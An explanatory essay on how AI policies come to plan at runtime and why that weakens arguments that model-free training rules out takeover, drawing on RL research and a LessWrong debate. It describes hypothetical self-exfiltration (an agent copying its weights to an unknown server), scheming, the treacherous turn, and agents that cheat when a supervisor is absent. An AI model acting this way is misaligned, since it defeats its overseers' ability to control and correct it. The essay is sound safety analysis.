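# Planning by an AI policy at runtime, and the risk that it plans a takeover

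## Planning during training and planning at runtime

An AI system plans at runtime if, while in use, it chooses among possible actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. A chess program does this when it tries out lines of play before each move. Many other systems do not, or at least not obviously, and instead respond to a situation as training taught them to respond to similar ones. This matters for safety because a system that plans at runtime may choose a course of action that never occurred in its training. In the worst case, that course of action is a takeover, in which an AI gains power over people that they did not intend to give it and could not take back. The risk depends on three separate things: whether a system can plan, whether its plans determine what it does, and whether those plans include takeover.

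Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes an agent that observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the *reward* after each step. Training aims to maximize the total reward over the long run. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, but Sutton and Barto's definition covers anything from a lookup table to "extensive computation such as a search process", so an agent with a policy may or may not plan.

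A *world model* is a representation that predicts the consequences of an action. *Search* means comparing several possible courses of action before choosing one. Training is *model-free* if the algorithm has no built-in world model and learns from rewards the agent has experienced. A *reactive policy* acts on learned associations, without working out consequences at the time.

Reactive policies can look remarkably far-sighted. One of the textbook's early examples is a program that learns tic-tac-toe. It keeps a table with one number for every board position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there, and it mostly picks the move that leads to the highest number. After such a move it shifts the number for the earlier position, V(S), a little towards the number for the later one, V(S′):

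V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads back from the last moves to the first. The program learns to set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, although it has no model of that opponent and never looks past its own next move. Someone who only watched it play could easily think it was planning.

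### Two uses for a world model

An agent with a world model can use it in two ways. In *background planning*, as Sutton and Barto call it, the agent uses the model to improve its policy or stored values for many situations before it has to act in them. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses the model to choose one action for the situation it is in. It plans afresh at the next step, typically after discarding the intermediate results.

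The classic background planner is Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, an early draft of the textbook's chapter on planning, describes how it works. The agent takes a real action, updates its stored values from the result, and records the result in its model. Before the next real action, it revisits some remembered situations in the model and updates its values as though these imagined steps were real. In a maze of 47 squares, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five imagined steps per real step it needed about five runs, and with fifty it needed three.

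Decision-time planning delays each action, which is acceptable in chess but a problem in tasks that need quick reactions. However, a poor model does less harm in decision-time planning than in background planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, point out that a background planner writes its model's mistakes into its stored values, where they can do lasting damage. In the decision-time methods they study, imagined experience affects only the current action.

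The textbook distinction is between planning to make one choice and planning to improve the policy in general. For a system that a company trains and then releases, it also matters when the planning happens. *Training-time planning* uses a model or a search to produce or improve the policy, and it is finished by release. *Runtime planning* is decision-time planning by the released system, and it can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw. A system can involve either, both or neither.

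AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches both during training and when it plays. Its neural network can also choose moves with the search turned off, in which case the player was trained with planning but runs no search itself. Dreamer, a line of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also plans only during training. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, trains its policy on experience imagined in that model, and then acts directly from the policy. Alver and Precup class Hafner's work with Dyna as background planning. DQN, a DeepMind program for Atari games, is an ordinary reactive agent. Model-free training gave its network an estimated value for each joystick action, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising combination, a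 model-free agent that plans at runtime. The agent is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

| | Deployed policy does not plan | Deployed policy plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning used in training** | AlphaZero's network alone; Dreamer | AlphaZero with its search on |
| **No planning used in training** | DQN | A model-free agent that has learned to plan |

The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also fits the bottom right cell because, according to Sutton and Barto, it used tree search in live play but not during learning. But engineers wrote AlphaGo's search, and they could turn it off or print out the moves it evaluated. If a network learns to plan inside its own activations (*latent planning*), there is no separate planning code to inspect, and its developers may not know that it plans.

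For the same reason, the left column is less certain than it looks. No search program runs when AlphaZero's network plays alone, but experiments are needed to find out whether a large network that learned to match a search has picked up some look-ahead within its own layers.

### One search, two jobs

AlphaZero can occupy two cells because tree search is useful both for picking a move and for producing training data. In AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, the program builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. On each pass it follows branches downwards, favouring moves that have scored well, that it has seldom tried, or that the network rates as likely. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, takes the network's estimate of who will win from there, and uses that estimate to update the average score of every move on the path. After 1,600 passes, which took about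 0.4 seconds in training, it picks a move according to how often it followed each branch from the root.

In a match, that is all there is to it, and the tree has done its work once the program has moved. In training, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also kept the results. For a position *s* their network outputs a list of move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the winner. The search, guided by both, returns a list of move probabilities **π** that usually favours much stronger moves. The game then runs to its end and yields the real winner *z*. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

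l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts of the winner. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** penalises move probabilities that differ from what the search found, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. According to DeepMind (2017), this loop started from random play and used no human games. Each search fits the textbook definition of decision-time planning because it picks a move in a practice game. It is also training-time planning because the network learns from the outcome.

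Silver and colleagues also measured how much search adds after training. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. Taken at face value, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against the full system.

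Yet 3,055 is a very strong rating. AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, reached 3,144 in the same tournament while using its own search. Forty days of training on search results had evidently stored much of the search's skill in the network's weights, so the network could use it in a single pass.

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns the world model that it searches with. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not for others, on eight tasks ranging from Atari games to a small Go board. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full MuZero. The median score was 46.7% when the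 agent looked only one step ahead for learning and did not search when acting. Deeper search raised the median to 68.5% when the agent used it only to compute what the policy should learn, and to 66.7% when the agent used it only to choose actions during training. Overall, planning helped most during training and less when the trained agent acted.

When Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents in unfamiliar mazes, planning with a good enough model made up for small differences from training, but planning alone did not produce strong generalisation. A planner's choices in a new situation can only be as good as its predictions there. MuZero learned each game from scratch, so its predictions drew on little besides its training in that game. It is much less clear how far the result applies to systems with broad knowledge of the world.

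### The two tunnels

A small example shows what runtime planning changes. Over many runs, an agent has found that the left tunnel at a fork leads to a room with a reward of 5, and the right tunnel to one with a reward of 3. One day, before choosing, it sees the room on the right, which now holds a reward of 10.

An agent that uses stored values has a value of 5 for "left" and 3 for "right". Nothing it has just seen changes either value, so it goes left. An agent that plans at runtime instead has a world model in which left leads to the left room, right leads to the right room, and the right room holds a reward of 10. It recomputes the values, compares 5 with 10, and goes right at the first opportunity, even though it has never collected a reward of 10.

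The stored-value agent can catch up if it is still learning, but only by visiting the right tunnel. If each visit moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it finds, the value of "right" climbs from 3 to 3.7, 4.33, 4.90 and 5.41, overtaking "left" on the fourth visit. If the agent normally takes the tunnel with the higher estimate but picks at random one time in ten, it enters the right tunnel on about one run in twenty, so four visits take about eighty runs.

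A Dyna agent falls in between. Once its model contains the new reward, it can make the same four updates from imagined visits and change course without a real visit. This works only while the background process keeps running. If its developers stop training and release the policy with frozen values, it always goes left, like the model-free agent, no matter how much planning went into those values.

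Sutton and Barto use a similar maze to explain experiments on rats. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they gave some of the rats pellets followed by injections that made them sick. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. Those rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though pressing had never been followed by sickness. The usual explanation is that they had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea, and combined the two, though some psychologists prefer explanations without planning. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of practice. Pairing the pellets with sickness strongly reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had little effect after 500. Rats can apparently act from either foresight or habit, and long practice favours habit.

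A neural network can pass such tests without planning if its training taught it a shortcut. Suppose the contents of the rooms had varied throughout training, and the agent could always see them. A reactive network could then learn to turn towards the larger number without predicting what lies at the end of a tunnel, and it would go right as promptly as the planner. Researchers can easily avoid teaching this shortcut in an experiment with two tunnels, but it is hard to rule out for a system with a vast training history.

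### A working definition, and how to look inside

The planning agent at the fork has an explicit world model, which a programmer could open and read. A network from model-free training has no component with that label, so any definition of planning that demands one rules the network out before anyone has looked. Bush and colleagues drop the demand. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it

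- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- acts under their influence.

The stored-value agent does not meet the definition, because it stores a number for each turn and no sequence of actions. An agent that mapped out both tunnels, judged the right-hand one better, and then went left from habit would meet every condition except the last. It would be able to plan but would lack *plan-driven behaviour*, which is behaviour determined by the agent's planning. Bush and colleagues call their definition pragmatic, and other researchers define planning differently.

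Checking these conditions means looking at a network's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. In a linear probe, each possible answer *k* gets a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where *g* is the list of activations and *wₖ* is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The highest score wins. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, one of the questions was whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and if so in which direction. That makes five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes had just 160 weights.

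Probes should be small because a powerful enough classifier might work out the answer itself, even if the network had never represented it. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw board. If probes on the activations do much better than the baselines, the network has probably computed something that is not easy to read off the board. The network may still not use it, because activations can contain a perfectly accurate route that has no effect on the next move.

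To find out, researchers make a *causal intervention*, changing the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. One kind is *steering*, in which they push the activations in a chosen direction, often one that a probe has identified. Bush and colleagues intervened on the Sokoban agent's plan representations to make it form and carry out plans they had picked. Another kind is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another run. At the fork, researchers could run the agent once with 10 in the right room and once with 3, then repeat the second run with some of the activations from the first pasted in. If the agent now turns right, even though the right room holds 3, its choice depends on information in the pasted activations. If it still turns left, the information may be somewhere else in the network, or in several places at once, and ruling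 that out takes many more patches.

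## Why learning only from real experience may not rule out takeover plans

Suppose a company trains an agent entirely on real experience, with no planning in the training algorithm, and nothing like a takeover ever happens along the way. There is a natural argument that such an agent will not attempt one after release:

1. Reinforcement strengthens behaviour that the agent has tried and that earned a reward.
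2. The agent never tried a takeover in training, so no takeover ever earned it a reward.
3. In situations unlike those in training, the agent falls back on familiar behaviour.
4. Therefore the agent will not attempt a takeover.

This argument is fairly good for a reactive policy. The stored-value agent at the two tunnels missed the larger reward because it had never collected a reward like it. A takeover would be much harder to find by chance than the right-hand tunnel, because it takes many steps, most of them earn no reward by themselves, and developers would penalise any half-finished attempt they noticed.

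If the policy plans at runtime, the third premise fails. Planning is a planner's most familiar behaviour, so it can fall back on planning in a new situation and end up doing something it has never done. The first two premises can both remain true, because reinforcement strengthened planning for having worked.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers was often rewarded in training for copying large files, renting servers, opening accounts and setting programs to restart after a crash, all as part of ordinary jobs. It has never copied its own weights to a rented server that its developers don't know about, but it has carried out every kind of step in that plan many times. If it can predict what each step does, it can predict that the sequence ends with a copy of itself running where nobody can switch it off. Ten kinds of step can form a million different six-step sequences,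 and an agent can work out where most of them lead after trying only a few of them.

An agent that finds a takeover option won't necessarily choose it. The agent's predictions would have to be right without any rehearsal, and whatever it uses to score outcomes would have to rate this one highly. Because it learned both its predictions and its scoring in training, they may become unreliable when its plans involve unfamiliar situations. This is a version of the argument that learning only from real experience rules out takeover plans, and it is harder to dismiss than the original. Similarly, MuZero needed a good enough model to cope with Hamrick and colleagues' unfamiliar mazes.

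### How far planning can take an agent from its habits

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute a well-known argument for expecting *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. The argument is that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme and still score well in training, while only a few would make it score well without scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning implies neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than generalise. Yet networks trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems do generalise. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

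They also see reinforcement learning as close to imitation. Training makes actions that did well more likely and the others less likely, so behaviour in the training data is the best guide to what an AI will do later. In the comments, Belrose made a stronger version of this reassuring argument. She wrote that training optimises each pass through a language model to mimic patterns in its data, "nothing more, nothing less", and that the model will scheme in a given context only if scheming is likely there in the training text.

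Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that such arguments treat model-free agents as the central case and planning as a small correction. Belrose denied that planning would move an agent arbitrarily far from its trained tendencies. Search takes computation, and developers will run only as much of it as good performance needs.

The writer Gwern Branwen agreed that search takes computation but drew the opposite conclusion. An agent seeking the best result should keep searching as long as the likely improvement justifies the extra computation, which may take a long time on hard problems. Even tree search with random play and no trained policy converges on the best move if it runs long enough, so all of its final skill comes from search. Branwen also mentioned Move 37, a move from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that experts found bizarre but that turned out to be strong.

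The search rule in AlphaGo Zero shows how both of them can be right. On each pass, the program follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the probability that the trained network gives the move, *N* counts all passes from this position, *n* counts those that followed this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the network gives its favourite move a probability of 0.9, and that move averages 0.1. A strange move has a probability of only 0.001 but would average 0.3. Untried moves start at Q = 0. With c = 1, and leaving other moves aside, the search first tries the strange move after about 12,000 passes. From then on it spends nearly every pass there, and by about 24,000 passes it prefers the strange move to the favourite.

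With its training budget of 1,600 passes per move, AlphaGo Zero would have played the move its policy ranked first without evaluating the alternative. At the same speed, 24,000 passes would take about six seconds. A small search budget keeps the agent close to its learned behaviour, as Belrose expected, but developers can raise the budget after training, and they have a commercial reason to do so whenever it improves results.

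Another commenter hoped to find a general limit on runtime planning in the work of the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Bertsekas treats search at runtime as a single step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation, which the best possible values satisfy. The step starts from the trained value estimates and moves towards the exact solution. This might yield a bound on how much planning can improve on a trained policy. However, such a bound would do little to limit how different the new behaviour looks, because two courses of action can have almost the same value but otherwise be completely different.

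The repaired argument is stronger when applied to an example from Belrose and Pope's post. A hospital system asks a language model for *N* operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope expect a very large *N* to produce nonsense that happens to fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. Blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery would also prevent lawsuits, but nothing in the classifier's training on past medical plans would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

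Steiner accepted this for that design but denied that it carries over to others. The classifier rates a whole plan by its resemblance to past ones, whereas an agent with a good model of the hospital could work out what a plan would do, and so find radical changes that work. Search will also exploit errors in a world model, and a plan that looks good only because of such an error will fail in practice. The repaired argument is therefore strongest for agents with poor models of the world. It weakens as their knowledge improves, and broad knowledge is much of what developers are trying to give them.

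Branwen argued similarly that an AI able to manage staff or play poker must be able to model people in general, because learning a separate reaction to each person would be far too inefficient. The AI could also use that ability to deceive its developers. Another commenter, replying to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post from the same debate, attributed most of the danger to *direct optimisation*, where a system works out a solution to the problem in front of it, and less to simply scaling up generative models.

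Even some sceptics accept that the comparison with imitation has limits. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, asked whether AI systems would really fail to learn goal-directed reasoning if developers trained them directly on tasks that call for it. Alex Turner, who had defended much of Belrose and Pope's case in the thread, replied that aggressive training of that kind may well produce some goal-directed reasoning. He objected most strongly to arguments that treat such training the same as ordinary training on text.

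### Whether the planner has to be in the code

Steiner and Branwen mostly had in mind agents whose designers give them a search procedure. A company could respond by leaving that procedure out. Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) that this may not help, because large agents will probably learn to plan during ordinary reinforcement learning.

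Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied with a story in which the staff of a "Future Company X" write a reinforcement learning system with no planner in the source code. They reason that nothing can wipe out humanity without planning, so they stop worrying about the system's goals. Then planning emerges anyway, and humanity dies. Byrnes guessed that this was Sharkey's worry, and Sharkey said it captured the safety claim in his post fairly well.

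Byrnes's hunch was that the staff of Company X would probably be right. He granted that some planning can arise in a trained network, but he doubted that it would be good enough for the kind of deception and sudden betrayal that makes an AI very dangerous. He expected powerful future systems to have a planner that people wrote. But he could not prove his view, and he acknowledged the obvious counterexample of evolution, which produced humans without a planner in its "code".

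Sharkey leaned slightly the other way, citing the *Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton's observation that methods that learn using large amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human design. By the same pattern, a learned planner might be much better than a hand-written one. He also suggested a middle case, in which developers build a network that can easily learn to plan but don't force it to.

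Byrnes thought a learned planner would be much worse. He gave his reasons more fully in another discussion, about whether a planning agent could form inside the world model of a system that already has a planner. Such an agent would need its own way of learning values, imagining outcomes and replaying experience. He argued that searching arbitrary programs for that machinery would be extremely inefficient when the programmers have already supplied it. The argument is persuasive for a system with a planner in its code, but less so for Company X, whose network has no built-in planner to compete with and whose training may reward whatever planning it finds.

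The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied two years later shows that model-free training can produce a planner. It does not settle this dispute, because Byrnes had already allowed for some learned planning, and pushing boxes around a small grid is much simpler than outwitting people. Byrnes thinks the obvious way for an AI with a built-in planner to fail is to use it to make and carry out a plan to kill everyone, and he considers this problem unsolved. He thinks a developer can tell a lot about the danger by reading the source code, but if Sharkey is right, the developer also has to look inside the trained network.

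### Whether AlphaGo plans with its search off

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most detailed arguments that advanced AI might seek power over people. His employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, asked a range of people to review a draft, and he collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Carlsmith and one reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, found that they meant different things by "planning".

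Carlsmith had written that a *feedforward* network, which passes information through its layers once, without loops, could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a long trip or design part of a particle collider. Garfinkel asked him to compare AlphaGo with and without its tree search. Garfinkel counted the search as planning, but he saw no sense in which the network alone simulates the results of different moves. He thought the network might play as well as a person after enough training, but with a different kind of thinking behind its moves. As a test, he suggested that a planner can improve its decision by thinking for longer, without learning anything new, which the network alone cannot do.

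Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, thought that the network might, for all anyone knew, be simulating moves inside its layers. He expected that it eventually would be if its developers kept enlarging it and training it for longer. Garfinkel accepted that this was conceivable on a looser definition, but thought it would take a huge number of layers, far more than eight. (AlphaGo's policy network had 13, and the larger of AlphaGo Zero's networks had about 80.) Kokotajlo agreed that eight would be too few. People often think for seconds or minutes, at roughly a hundred sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought would take about a thousand steps.

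Another commenter thought the obstacle was smaller than it looked, because much of the benefit of search comes from the first few positions examined, and because a network can apply the same layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights.

Carlsmith then tried to define the difference. In his own sense, "Joe-planning", an agent plans if something like simulation happens inside it and helps determine its output in the right way. He took Garfinkel to also require that the simulation leave the agent with a better policy, so that an agent meeting the same problem again should be able to do better because of what it worked out the first time. He called this "Ben-planning".

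This does not quite fit Garfinkel's own example. A version of AlphaGo that throws away its search tree after every move would do no better on seeing the same position again, yet AlphaGo with search was Garfinkel's model of a planner. His test was about more time to think. That leaves three definitions, and they give different answers:

| What counts as planning | AlphaGo with search | Its network alone |
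|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences help determine the output | Yes | Unknown without looking inside |
| More time to think improves the decision | Yes | No |
| Thinking about a problem leaves the agent better at it next time | Not if it discards the tree | No |

Carlsmith thinks the argument for power-seeking needs only the definition in the top row. The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and he thinks this makes most sense for an agent that can use simulations to notice that power is useful. He imagines developers who have trained several planners, none of which sought power, and who then train a new one that can run better simulations. On some inputs, the new planner works out that gaining power would help, and it tries to gain power or starts to deceive the developers. It can do this without learning from its own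 planning.

Carlsmith accepted that an agent that improves itself by planning is more dangerous, because its behaviour can change without new data. He also worried about systems whose intelligence a developer can increase with a single setting, such as search depth, but treated that as a separate question. He acknowledged that an agent might learn power-seeking rules of thumb in training without simulating anything, but he found this version of the argument less convincing.

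Carlsmith's definition is close to the one that Bush and colleagues used, and planning that meets it is enough to refute the third premise of the reassuring argument. But Garfinkel's concern about depth still matters, because a network that looks two moves ahead in a board game also meets the definition and poses no threat. A plan to take control from people would need far more steps, and the agent would have to keep track of them in its activations or in notes it can read back.

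### Experiments on the treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for a case where an AI cooperates with people while it is weak and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues tried to make one happen in a small game (*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Michaël Trazzi built the original version from a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, with characters from the Zelda video games. The agent, Link, moves around a six-by-four grid and brings jewels called rupees to a shopkeeper, who gives him hearts, which are his reward. The shopkeeper also guards a machine that makes hearts, and Link loses the equivalent of 100 hearts if he uses it while the shopkeeper is alive. Link has a bow that kills the shopkeeper only half the time, and he loses about ten hearts if he misses.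 Halfway through the 200-step game, he receives a bow that never misses. Link gets the most hearts by delivering rupees for 100 steps, then shooting the shopkeeper and taking over the machine.

Trazzi's agent, which kept a table with a value for each action in each situation, learned to do this. But the game was the same every time, and the agent had memorised one sequence of moves. When Ashcraft and colleagues changed anything, even Link's starting square, it failed completely.

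They then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. To encourage a more general form of treachery, they placed Link and most of the objects at random and changed the rewards so that, once Link had the better bow, killing the shopkeeper earned more reward than honest work in every layout. No agent learned the treacherous turn. Even honest work was hard to learn, and agents that learned it stopped exploring and went on collecting rupees. They also suggest trying other reward functions, settings and network designs.

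Ashcraft and colleagues could produce the behaviour only by implanting it. They trained agents on eight copies of the game. In four, Link never got the better bow and only honest work earned rewards. In the other four, he had the bow from the start and only treachery earned rewards. In the test, Link found the bow partway through. The agents worked honestly until then and shot at the shopkeeper afterwards in 88% of games, or 75% for a variant trained only from starting positions where treachery earned more reward. A network that learned by imitating a scripted traitor did the same in 89% of games.

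A second game, Absent Supervisor, gave a similar result. The agent can take a forbidden short cut to its goal, but a supervisor, when present, punishes it. The supervisor was present in half the games, and agents learned to obey when it was there and cheat when it was not, with 100% accuracy. Ashcraft and colleagues do not count this as a true treacherous turn, because training had rewarded both behaviours directly.

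Agents that had not tried treachery and benefited from it did not become treacherous, even when it would have been to their advantage. This seems to support the reassuring argument, but treachery was available throughout training, so the experiments tested whether trial and error would discover it, not whether a released agent could work it out in advance. Nothing in the study suggests that the PPO agents planned, and the game gave them little to learn about the world beyond its few rules.

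The implanted agents are less reassuring in one respect. In training, the better bow was available either throughout a game or not at all, but the agents usually switched behaviour correctly when it appeared halfway through. So even a policy that may be purely reactive can combine two familiar behaviours in a sequence it has never carried out, provided each has its own cue. A planner could produce such a sequence without those cues and without any reward for the treacherous part.

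A better test would let the agent use the bow only after training has ended. The agent could first learn from unrewarded recordings what the bow does to ice blocks and shopkeepers. Researchers would then run the agent with planning enabled and with planning disabled. If it shot the shopkeeper and headed for the machine only with planning enabled, and if changing its predictions about the bow changed what it did, that would be good evidence against the third premise. If the agent predicted the bow's effects correctly but planning made no difference, the reassuring argument would have passed this test, at least in that game.

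To extend such a result to powerful systems, defenders of the argument would have to show that agents stay close to their trained behaviour as their world models improve and they use more compute for search. Byrnes's version needs evidence that planners that arise without any code to support planning stay too weak to be dangerous in much larger networks. Those who worry about learned planning have a different problem with language models, which are trained on many stories and essays about AI takeover. A model that attempts a takeover may be repeating that text, so they would have to show that it is acting on its own predictions about its situation.

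## How training can produce a policy that plans

Ashcraft and colleagues' agents had little to gain from planning in such a simple game. A network is more likely to start planning when its habits stop working. Developers can also make planning more likely, sometimes without meaning to, by training the network to copy a search program, connecting it to a world model, or training it to predict text written by people who plan.

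### Tasks too varied for habit

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how planning could arise by itself. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, over network weights. *Learned optimisation*, or *mesa-optimisation*, occurs when that search finds a network that runs its own search, such as one that plans at runtime.

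A policy can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, so it doesn't need to learn to search. In Go, and in most real work, nearly every situation is new. Without search, the policy would have to learn responses to all of these situations during training. With search, it only has to find a good action for the situation it faces at runtime.

Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It costs *f(x)* bits to produce a network that can do *x* bits of searching at runtime, and whatever is left goes into stored responses, spread over the *N* situations. The best choice of *x* maximises

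(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose it takes 20 bits of training to add one bit of runtime search, which improves the response in every kind of situation by one bit. If there are only 10 kinds of situation, it is better to use those 20 bits on stored responses, because each would improve by 2 bits. With 100 kinds, each stored response would improve by only 0.2 bits, so search is better.

Real situations share many features, so habits can work in more of them than the model implies. The formula also describes the best outcome of training, which gradient descent may not reach. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than having none. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and it is one reason to take Byrnes's doubts about learned planners seriously.

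A preference for simple networks would probably favour search as well. A list of every turn on the route through a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding routes. Training that favours simple networks might therefore produce one that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

Sharkey's case for learned optimisation relies on agents with memory, which can learn within an episode. Reinforcement learning normally changes an agent's weights after the agent has acted. If the reward moves to a new place in every episode, those changes come too late, and the agent has to find the reward using its activations or other memory. *From memories to maps* (2025) describes this as an outer loop that sets the weights and an inner loop that learns each new task through memory and internal state.

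An inner loop need not involve planning. Suppose an agent tries the right tunnel, finds a reward of 10, and turns right again on its next run. It has learned within the episode, but it may only be keeping a running score for each turn. Behavioural tests like the ones on rats can help distinguish this from planning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports "planning-like" behaviour in model-free agents that had to find food-like resources and deal with predators in a large arena. These agents were recurrent networks, which carry activations from one step to the next. The evidence is stronger for the Sokoban agent, because Bush and colleagues could change its plans by intervening inside the network.

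### Copying a search

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained very strong chess networks without building in a search. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15 billion estimates. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

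The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using 400 passes of search. Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle score, since only about 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The network was still weaker than its teacher, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated about 400 points higher in a tournament between programs.

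The network outputs a score for a single move, so any plan would have to be in its activations. Its play suggests that it does not keep a plan from one move to the next. In winning positions, several moves scored close to 100%, and the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning until it no longer had a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when all of the top five scored above 99%.

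That leaves open whether the network looks ahead within its layers each time it chooses a move, as Kokotajlo thought AlphaGo's network might. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Those with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with four solved 41%, and those with eight or more solved about 80%. This is consistent with the networks needing depth to look ahead, but deeper networks may also just be better at recognising patterns.

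### Connecting a world model

Sharkey's middle case was a network that can easily learn to plan but doesn't have to. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger built something very close to it in *Thinker* (2023). Before each real action, their agent typically takes 19 imaginary ones. For each of these, it picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent either continues from there or goes back to the start. It sees a short summary of what it has tried, including the average and best predicted returns.

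MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure by hand, but a Thinker agent has to learn how to search. Its imaginary moves earn no reward, so they help only if they lead to better real moves, and the agent can ignore them. In Sokoban, the Thinker agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames, while the same learning algorithm without imaginary moves solved 56.7%. Both had the same amount of real experience, but the Thinker agent used far more computation per move.

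Chung and colleagues could watch the agent plan because the world model produces images of the positions it predicts. In one example, the agent imagined four routes that pushed different boxes towards their targets. It then followed the third route, which had a high predicted return, for its next five moves. A developer worried about such an agent could read its imagined moves or disconnect the world model, but neither would reveal any further planning in the network's activations.

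### Predicting what people write

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The text contains many plans, in everything from recipes and project proposals to histories of wars, and it often records how they turned out. Representing what a character wants and what each step of a scheme would achieve helps the model predict how the scheme continues. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of modelling to encourage learned optimisation, because a system that can reason about how people optimise could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. They thought this might apply to any task where people produced the training data.

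Ruoss and colleagues also tested a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, on chess puzzles. Given the written record of each game, it solved 66.5% of the puzzles, while AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1% without search. The language model might have solved them by planning or by recognising patterns, but either way it had learned a good deal about a planning problem from text.

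Pretraining also weakens the reassuring argument about agents that learn only from real experience. An agent built from a pretrained language model may already be able to plan and to predict how people, companies and computers will respond, including in situations its reinforcement learning never covered. Further training on long tasks would strengthen whichever of these abilities earned rewards.

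### What a capable agent must know about the world

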